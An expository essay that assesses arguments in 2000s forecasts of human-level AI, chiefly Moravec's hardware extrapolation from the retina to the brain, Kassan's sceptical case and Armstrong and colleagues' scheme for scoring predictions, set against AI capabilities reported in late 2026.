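# Arguments in AI Forecasts of the 2000s: Which Held Up and Which Did Not

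## The forecasts of the 2000s and how to judge an argument in hindsight

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with getting machines to do things that take intelligence in people. In the 2000s, researchers, inventors, philosophers and journalists argued about how far it would advance. They argued in best-selling books, in magazine features, at academic meetings and at an annual conference at Stanford. Some expected a machine with the general abilities of a person within a few decades. Others thought that goal was very distant or that pursuing it was futile.

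People usually called the goal human-level AI, and most now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both terms mean a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people do, but definitions vary beyond that. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), wrote of "human-comparable cognitive performance". Douglas Lenat, who ran the largest knowledge project in AI, aimed at a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell the program from a person in written conversation on any subject. Other writers would not count a machine as the equal of a person unless it was conscious. A forecast can come true on one of these definitions and fail on another, so it is only fair to judge each forecaster by the definition they used.

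Enough has happened since the 2000s to check the forecasts made then, but dates alone are a poor test of the arguments behind them. A forecaster may have named the right year by luck, despite bad reasoning, or missed by ten years and still understood what the outcome depended on.

### AI in the middle of the 2000s

The field began with a 1955 proposal by four scientists, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. The organisers expected a significant advance on at least one of these. Fifty years later nobody had built a machine with general abilities, and critics were citing the proposal against the field. Peter Kassan, in *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), remarked that the two-month project was still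 going, with tens of thousands of people working on it. He divided their work into connectionism, computationalism and robotics, three branches that had little to do with one another.

Connectionism is the study of artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by weights w₁ to wₙ, adds the products and outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where f is a simple curve or a threshold. Programmers set the weights by training the network on examples rather than choosing each weight by hand. After each batch of examples, the computer measures how far the output was from the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute.

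The networks of the time were small. Kassan described the typical one as having at most 64 input units, about as many in the middle layer, and between one and 256 outputs. Some working systems were bigger (the networks that read handwritten cheques in the late 1990s had tens of thousands of weights), but there was no sign that a larger version would hold a conversation. Kassan also cited a 1988 prediction that the world would by now be full of "neuroprocessors" with about 100 million artificial neurons each.

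Computationalists worked with symbols and rules that people wrote by hand. Their great difficulty was common sense, which Kassan illustrated with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Replacing "advocated" with "feared" makes "they" refer to the committee instead of the group. Grammar allows both readings, so a reader chooses between them by knowing about committees and marches.

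Lenat's answer was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 whose staff typed in everyday facts one at a time in a formal language. Lenat projected that by 1994 Cyc would hold 30 to 50 per cent of "consensus reality" and would be able to learn more by reading, and that by 2001 it would have knowledge as broad and deep as a human's. R. V. Guha, his main collaborator, left in 1994 and told a journalist the next year that Cyc was "generally viewed as a failed project". In 2002 Lenat was still saying on the project's website that success was close.

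Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a humanoid robot named Cog that was meant to behave first like a six-month-old baby and later like a two-year-old child. According to Kassan, it never reached the six-month level.

Machine vision was no further along. In June 2008 the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description of the objects, how they relate to one another and what is happening. They added that no program came close, and that image understanding remained one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Their account of what computers could not do that year is fair, whether or not the test has anything to do with consciousness.

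### The futurists

The optimists pointed to hardware. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. The industry kept near that pace for decades. Moore's law, as this became known, is an observed regularity with no physical principle behind it. People came to use the term to mean that computers become twice as powerful every 18 months. Kassan complained about this looser version, though he used it himself when he wrote that a personal computer of his day should be about a hundred thousand times more powerful than one of 25 years before. His arithmetic is right, since 25 years contain about 16.7 doublings at that rate, and 2 to the power 16.7 is a little over 100,000.

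Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, had built a larger claim on such trends. In 1983 he declared that a "technological singularity" was coming, a point past which machines smarter than people would drive events and nobody could predict what would happen. Ten years later, in an essay for NASA, he named three causes. Technology was accelerating at a steady rate; a machine of greater than human intelligence would design better machines, which would design better ones still; and people would compete to get there first because the winner stood to gain so much. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the movement that followed him.

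Ray Kurzweil, a successful inventor, brought the idea to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He granted that any single technology grows fast for a while and then levels off, in an S-curve. But he argued that each technology builds on the last, so the chain of S-curves adds up to exponential growth that does not level off. He called this the law of accelerating returns and extended it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to the 2040s, when he expected human and machine intelligence to merge. Critics considered this closer to religion than to science.

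Others held a more cautious version. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the great transformation would come if present trends continued and superintelligent machines were feasible, and he thought both conditions likely but not certain. Fisher and Severini call Vinge's and Kurzweil's position "strong transformationalism" and Bostrom's "weak". The difference matters when judging their arguments, because a claim that something is inevitable needs far better support than a claim that it is likely.

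### The sceptics

Kassan wrote for *Skeptic*, the magazine of the Skeptics Society, whose readers were used to articles on psychics and UFOs. Michael Shermer introduced him there as a computer scientist. Kassan was responding to news from March 2005 that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had founded a company to reach human-level AI by applying neuroscience. Newspapers across the United States had reported the idea as new. Kassan replied that it was old and its prospects were poor.

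In the article, subtitled *The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, he also argued that none of the field's three branches would succeed. He thought modelling the brain would fail because of its scale and because neuroscientists had no unifying theory of it. Symbols and rules would fail, in his view, because human language and expertise do not work that way. He thought the roboticists faced the problems of both. Faster computers would not help, he argued, because "there aren't any programs" to run on them. He closed with a comparison to flight. Within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane there were airlines, helicopters and jets, whereas fifty years of AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". He called the field a "degenerating research program", a term from the philosophy of science for a line of work whose followers keep patching their theory but no longer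 discover anything with it.

Kassan gave many separate reasons for scepticism, but no date and no single proof of impossibility. Some reasons were about what researchers had failed to do so far and others about what no one could ever do, and he moved between the two with little warning. His article is useful in hindsight because it contains most of the decade's sceptical arguments, but they have to be judged separately.

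Two years later the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* gave most of an issue to the singularity. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), was scathing about Kurzweil's promise that some people then alive would live indefinitely. Zorpette noticed that believers often arrived at timetables just short enough that they themselves would be saved. He disputed the schedule but accepted their main premise, writing that the brain is "a very powerful and very odd computer" and that re-creating its functions in a machine is a matter of time.

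The contributors split along similar lines in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a condensed edition of the issue. The science writer John Horgan argued that neuroscientists had no idea how a brain makes a mind, and leading neuroscientists had agreed on record. Koch and Tononi expected conscious machines eventually, by a route unlike the popular scenarios. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist behind Cog, held that people are machines and that engineers could in principle reproduce the rules by which they run. The economist Robin Hanson described what societies with such machines would look like, and Vinge wrote the final piece. Much of the issue concerned consciousness and immortality, and several contributors treated them and machine intelligence as a single question. The questions are easy to separate, because a machine might do all the intellectual work that people do without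 any progress on the questions about uploading a mind.

### Five arguments and how to sort them

Taken together, believers and sceptics relied on five kinds of argument:

- Hardware extrapolation: computing power is growing at a known rate, so one can work out when it will reach what intelligence needs and expect human-level AI at about that time.
- The theory-first claim: nobody can build intelligence until somebody understands what it is, and nobody does.
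- Copying the brain: engineers could scan a particular brain in detail and run a working model of it on a computer (whole brain emulation), and so get its intelligence without a theory of it.
- The failure-history argument: AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and have failed every time, so the present promises will fail too.
- The no-demand argument: specialised machines, or people, do each job better or more cheaply, so nobody would build or buy a general one.

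These are claims of different sorts, and evidence against one may not count against another. Armstrong and colleagues define a prediction as any statement about future AI that events could prove false, and they distinguish four types. Timelines and outcome predictions give a date for a milestone. Scenarios are conditional claims, such as that mass unemployment will follow if somebody builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are conditional on someone's decision. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of whole brain emulation, which amounts to a claim that people who carry out the steps will end up with an AI. The last type, issues and metastatements, includes claims about obstacles and about the field as a whole, such as the physicist David Deutsch's view that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

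They also sort predictions by six kinds of support. A causal model describes causes and their effects, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, and their standard example is Moore's law. The outside view bases a prediction on how similar cases turned out. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

In this scheme, hardware extrapolation yields a timeline from a non-causal model. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Moore's law only gives the date at which computers reach a certain speed. The forecaster must still judge whether that speed is enough for AI, however precise the curve looks. The theory-first claim is a metastatement supported by philosophical argument. Kassan's record of broken promises is an outside view. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had taken the same view in 1965, when he described a cycle in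 AI of early success, lofty claims and disappointment. The no-demand argument fits the scheme least well, because it is a prediction about buyers and investors, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between grind and insight, a distinction that runs through the whole debate. Some goals can be reached through hard work and money, and project managers can say roughly when. Others need an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture in mathematics that was still open when they wrote, and they asked how anyone would predict the year of its proof. Most forecasters who relied on Moore's law assumed that AI needed only grind, while the theory-first camp assumed that it needed insight. Neither side had much evidence, and the two assumptions lead to quite different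 levels of confidence about dates.

### Four scores

An argument can go wrong in several places, and a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't show which. Suppose a magazine columnist had written in 1985: "Computers become ten times faster every five years. By 2010 they will therefore be a hundred thousand times faster than today. So in 2010 a computer will beat the world chess champion." This argument gets four separate scores, as follows.

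| Score | What it judges | The chess column |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Whether the statements that the forecaster argued from were true | Pass: computers did speed up at about that rate |
| Inference | Whether the conclusion would follow, or at least become likely, if the premises were true | Fail: nothing in the column connects speed with strength at chess |
| Conclusion | Whether the event happened, by the forecaster's own definition | Pass: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match |
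| Timing | Whether it happened at about the stated time | Fail: the match took place in 1997, thirteen years early |

The columnist was right about computers and right that the champion would lose, but gave no reason to believe the prediction about the champion. One could repair the argument by adding the premise that chess programs get reliably stronger as their hardware gets faster. Engineers in 1985 had some evidence for this. The argument would still have been incomplete because, as Kassan noted, the victory also took a great deal of extra programming and chess knowledge.

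Repairs of this kind are a normal part of judging a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the forecaster's unstated assumptions, because experts who seem to talk past each other often disagree about one of them. They also recommend reducing an argument to the most reasonable version that events could refute. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that no machine could be a mind. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, but the intuition behind it leads to a weaker, testable prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. The risk is that a critic may choose a feeble version of an opponent's argument, or an admirer may weaken a claim until it cannot fail.

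Trends need a separate test because they have no mechanism to inspect. Armstrong and colleagues propose asking whether a trend would still have appeared if history had gone a little differently. They think Moore's law passes fairly well, assuming a surviving technological civilisation and perhaps a free market. Hanson had proposed a model in which humanity goes through a series of revolutions (hunting, farming, industry) at intervals that can be used to predict the next one. They think this model does badly on the test, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have greatly changed any of those dates.

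Not every score applies to every argument. A forecaster who gave no date gets no score for timing. A prediction that something will not happen within twenty years can pass once the twenty years are up. A prediction that it will never happen can fail but cannot pass, so the best mark it can get is "open".

### Hindsight

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was predictable, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving readers an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different things about how it had ended, then asked how likely each outcome had been on the facts in the account. Readers rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. Armstrong and colleagues add that people also misremember having been right when they were wrong.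 For that reason, Armstrong and colleagues go by what a forecaster published at the time and disregard later clarifications.

For the AI forecasts, the bias now works mostly against the sceptics. People who use a talking computer every day will find it hard to take seriously Kassan's 2006 claim that natural language was "an insurmountable barrier". In the early 2010s, the bias favoured the sceptics. At the start of 2012, neural networks were still a minority interest, Cyc had not become intelligent, and no program could describe a photograph. Nearly everything Kassan had observed about the state of the field still held, and six more years without human-level AI seemed to count in his favour. That autumn, a neural network trained on graphics chips won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the following decade, researchers built on that result until Kassan's description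 no longer fitted the field.

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues looked again at the Dartmouth proposal and judged its predictions obviously very wrong, since the tasks on its list "haven't been successfully completed even today". They called Dreyfus "astoundingly prescient", partly for claiming that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. Both judgments were reasonable at the time. By 2026 machines were using language and solving problems once reserved for people, so the Dartmouth predictions now look much too early rather than mistaken, and Dreyfus's claim about ambiguity looks like a good description of the programs of 1965.

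A claim that something will not happen gains a little support every year until the year it fails, so anyone who scores the debate early will favour the doubters. Changing the verdict when new evidence comes in is not bias, but it is a mistake to suppose that a sensible person in 2006 should have foreseen that evidence. A fair account therefore states both whether a premise was true and whether the forecaster had good grounds for it at the time. It also dates its verdicts, because those of December 2026 may need revision, as those of 2014 did.

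### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Language models matter most for the comparison. A language model is a very large neural network that its developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights. A network that predicts text well has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many models now take in images as well as text. People call a model an agent when it can also run programs, search the web and edit files over many steps.

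The laboratories now measure on their own staff how far such agents can replace skilled people. OpenAI published figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them. In October the company's agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished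 models for users.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported a slightly different measure, the share of the company's own AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share was about 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The ratings come partly from Claude itself, so the exact percentage calls for some care.

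At their best, the models do work that very few people can do. On 9 November, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In October, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs, but withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

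AI's weak points are judgement, reliability and physical work. OpenAI's researchers complained to interviewers about "AI slop" and about their agents' sense of what is worth trying. In the cases the interviewers sampled, the researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They reported that an agent had helped to produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may be catching up with people in this respect. Anthropic reported substantial progress in robotics evaluations, but that is far from a machine that can do a plumber's job.

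People disagree about whether all this means human-level AI is close, even when they accept the same figures. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied how AI affected Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The assessors thought AI assistance had probably caused most of the increase, but they ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Two weeks later, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

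The pace of AI development alarms some of the people leading it. Jeremy Kahn, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. Others doubt how much can be extrapolated from recent progress. METR is best known for a graph of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Many readers infer from its steep rise that machines will soon replace much of office work, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes that inference. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers regard language models as a dead end and want new designs.

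Fisher and Severini think such disagreements have always been mainly about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run, rather than about technical matters. Much the same questions divided Kurzweil from his critics in 2005. The old milestones have also settled little. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI's staff recalled that when computers passed the Turing test, as most people understand it, daily life went on much as before.

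## Extrapolating computing power to the level of the human brain

Forecasters who relied on hardware started from two premises that can be checked against numbers: that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at about its past rate, and that the amount of computing the human brain does could be estimated. They counted how many doublings separated a cheap computer from the brain and multiplied by the time each doubling takes. This told them when a cheap computer would be fast enough for human-level AI, whether or not the software existed by then.

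In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) made the version of this extrapolation that later writers debated most. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) and expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's robots at Carnegie Mellon University steered by camera, so he knew how much computing power machine vision needed. In his experience, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line on a mottled background, and 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road. He thought 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in a cluttered bin, a task that took existing programs about an hour at 10 MIPS.

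To relate these figures to the brain, he needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, and he chose the retina. It sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's work comes to

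100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the two gives 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check rules out few other estimates, because nobody has measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

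The step from retina to brain is the weakest. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also thought Moravec should have scaled by the number of neurons rather than by volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 1 to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but it would make it too large.) Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, and so should get the most computing out of each cubic centimetre whatever the size of the cells.

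Even if volume is the right measure, he seems to have got the retina's volume wrong. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but it lines most of the inside of the eyeball and covers about 11 square centimetres. If it is half a millimetre thick, as he said, the brain has about 3,000 times its volume, and the estimate falls to about 3 million MIPS. Deep Blue would then have had the power of a whole human brain, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about Kasparov.

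In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called the calculation a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

### Other estimates of the brain's computing

Moravec had already revised his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10¹² operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴. At first he also changed his forecast of when computers would reach that power. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary power in about ten years, and by the end of the 1970s he thought a supercomputer could have it in about 20, given an effort as large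 as the weapons laboratories'. From 1988 on, he hardly changed the date. In the book he expected a 10,000-dollar computer to have the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he expected a 1,000-dollar computer to have ten times that power by about 2030, because prices had fallen faster than he had projected.

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, reported a similar estimate used by singularity enthusiasts, in which 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons) each handle ten signals per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ operations per second. The two totals nearly agree, but partly by luck, since the second estimate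 assumes ten times as many connections and a twentieth of the signaling rate.

The most careful estimate came later. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, an American funder. He counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. His main method follows the signals between cells:

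- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- A neuron fires on average 0.1 to 1 times a second, far less often than Kurzweil assumed.
- So between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
- Modelling the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying its number of synapses by the spikes each receives per second and the FLOP needed to process each spike. This gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

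| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching in brains and circuits | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of cells in the cortex | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | Connections times firing rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals across synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

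Carlsmith cautioned that an estimate of the brain's computing power gives an amount that should be enough to match the brain's abilities, but the minimum could be much lower. Similarly, counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows how many are enough to cross that river, though a better engineer might need far fewer.

Carlsmith also reworked the retina method. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can, for example, anticipate motion and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its signals use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain is near the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, and has held up better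 than the measurements he based it on.

### Computation inside neurons

All these counts of signals leave out what happens inside the cells. Horgan objected that singularity enthusiasts assumed that spikes, the electrical pulses neurons send, account for all of the brain's computing. Synapses constantly form, strengthen and dissolve. The visual system alone has scores of distinct cell types, and hormones and growth factors alter how cells behave. If a neuron is more like a small computer than a switch, with computation happening in its branches and chemistry, then estimates based on counting spikes could be far too low.

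Kassan had estimated this two years earlier in *Skeptic*. He thought a model of the brain would need tens of thousands to millions of numbers for each synapse, and might have to process them a thousand times a second. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 10²¹ to 10²³ numbers a second, at least ten million times Moravec's estimate.

One attempt to imitate a single neuron with a deep neural network could imply that matching the whole brain takes 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith took such figures seriously but put the chance that more than this is required below 10 per cent. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can omit the rest, however intricate the chemistry. He added that chemical signalling tends to be slower, less precisely aimed or less common than spiking,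 so including it should not raise the total much. Most of the experts who had formed a view agreed with him, but the science is far from settled.

Language models now provide another kind of evidence. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. At 30 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone talks, that is about 10¹³ FLOP per second. GPT-3 was much less capable than a person, but its successors write programs and prove theorems without simulating the chemistry of synapses. Kassan's figure may well be right for simulating a brain in full detail, but it looks far too high as an estimate of what intellectual work requires.

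### The price of computing since 1998

To estimate how fast computing power was growing, Moravec plotted the cost of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of the book he was then finishing, he wrote that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. He set his target price at $1,000 because a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only once it cost less than a human.

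He knew that engineers were predicting the end of the trend. They had also done so in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, but progress then sped up. He expected the industry to shrink features below 0.1 micrometres, first with existing methods and then with new devices that use the wave behaviour of electrons. The industry did get far below 0.1 micrometres, but using reshaped versions of the ordinary transistor.

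A personal computer of 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, a millionth of the target, so it had 20 doublings to go. The date depends heavily on how long each one takes:

| Time per doubling | Year in which 100 MIPS becomes 100 million |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2027 |
| 24 months | 2037 |
| 30 months | 2047 |

Moravec's forecast of the 2020s left some room for delay, which proved necessary. In the mid-2000s chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds because the chips were getting too hot, and single processors improved much more slowly after that. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years.

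Whether Moravec's machine exists in 2026 depends on which chips and what kind of arithmetic one counts. Carlsmith put the 2020 price of a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at about 10,000 dollars for up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 1,000 dollars bought up to 10¹³. At Epoch's rate, that figure would grow about fivefold by 2026, to 5 × 10¹³, which is half of Moravec's target. Gaming chips are cheaper. Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 in January 2025 at 999 dollars, rated at about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and more than 10¹⁴ in the lower-precision arithmetic that suffices for neural networks. The card uses the whole budget and still needs a computer around it, but on this count Moravec was right to within about a factor of two.

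However, a graphics card's FLOPS cannot be compared directly with Moravec's MIPS figures, which he took from benchmark tests of calculation and memory on a variety of programs. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when its thousands of small processors perform the same arithmetic on different data, and most programs cannot use it that way. An eight-core desktop processor running at five billion cycles a second, with each core completing four to eight instructions per cycle, reaches between 160,000 and 320,000 MIPS. The target is 300 to 600 times higher. The processor's speed implies a doubling roughly every two and a half years since 1997, and at that rate Moravec's machine would arrive in the late 2040s.

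The FLOP count is the fairer of the two measures, but only because AI turned out to rely on neural networks, which consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. If human-level AI had required the kind of program that most researchers were writing in 1998, with long chains of rules and branching decisions, the graphics card would be of little use and Moravec's forecast would be off by decades. As for his premises, Moravec was right that prices would keep falling steeply but wrong about the yearly doubling.

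The brain estimate is harder to assess. People who agree on hardware prices can still disagree about whether a computer has matched the brain. In December 2017 AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, estimated only a 30 per cent chance that human-level hardware was already available at a human-level cost.

### Parallel chips and large budgets

Moravec stressed neither of the two developments that contributed most to AI's computing power. One was the move to chips with thousands of simple processors. He mentioned "multiprocessor chips with over 100,000 MIPS" once, as something the industry could make within a decade, but experience had made him wary of unusual hardware. In the 1998 exchange, he told the commentators that he had spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he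 never got more than 40 MIPS from it, twice the 20 MIPS of the computer on his desk.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested in the same exchange that cheap reprogrammable chips could handle the most demanding computation inside an ordinary computer. Moravec granted that specialised hardware was sometimes worthwhile, naming graphics chips as an example outside AI, but said the advantage "may be fleeting", since ordinary processors had already caught up with the special chips in modems. Clemmensen replied that hardware designers would then find harder jobs for special chips. Later events supported Clemmensen, as graphics chips kept their advantage over ordinary processors and researchers used them to train the network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012.

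The other development was spending. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and that their successors would pass it within ten years. But he expected AI to have to wait for cheap machines, because he did not think anyone would use supercomputers for it. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when human beings are plentiful and cheap.

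That is a good argument if the supercomputer does the work of one person. It might do much more, because a robot's learning can be copied, as Moravec explained elsewhere in the same article. A factory could train the software once on a computer a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own and install the result in every robot it sold, dividing the cost of the large computer among all the copies. AI companies came to work in roughly this way, though they spend far more than he imagined. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Their combined capacity is about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a million times Moravec's estimate for a brain.

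Carlsmith emphasised the difference between the hardware needed to run an AI system and the hardware needed to train it. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Moravec's 1,000-dollar machine, performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, would have needed about a century to do that. Moravec based his date on the price of a machine that could run a mind, but the companies that built the leading models were paying for machines to train one.

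The raw computing speed had been available for some time before that. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in the mid-2000s. Horgan conceded in 2008 that they would probably pass 10¹⁶ within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011, but no one had a program that could create a mind on any of these machines.

### Whether Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010

Moravec's record is disputed because of this gap between the first machine with enough computing power and the first cheap one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), who was among the first to work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against forecasts of this kind through an imaginary dialogue. It opens with a fictional Moravec announcing that, according to *Mind Children*, "strong AI" would arrive around 2010. If *Mind Children* did predict that, the prediction failed badly.

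Several readers replied that Moravec had predicted no such thing. In the comments, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quoted what seemed to be the relevant sentence. Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, the ten trillion operations per second "required for a humanlike computer" would be available in a 10-million-dollar supercomputer before 2010 and in a 1,000-dollar personal computer by 2030. Christiano thought this meant that Moravec expected AI itself somewhere between those years, with broad error bars. Yudkowsky replied to another commenter that Moravec might have revised a failing prediction between 1988 and 1998.

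Moravec's other statements make that unlikely. A section of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. A published description of the book also says he expected human equivalence within forty years. In *The Universal Robot*, written in 1991, well before any deadline was near, he predicted that robots that could reason and had most human abilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040. In his 2004 history, he recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI had seemed unlikely to him, so he based *Mind Children* on the price of small computers.

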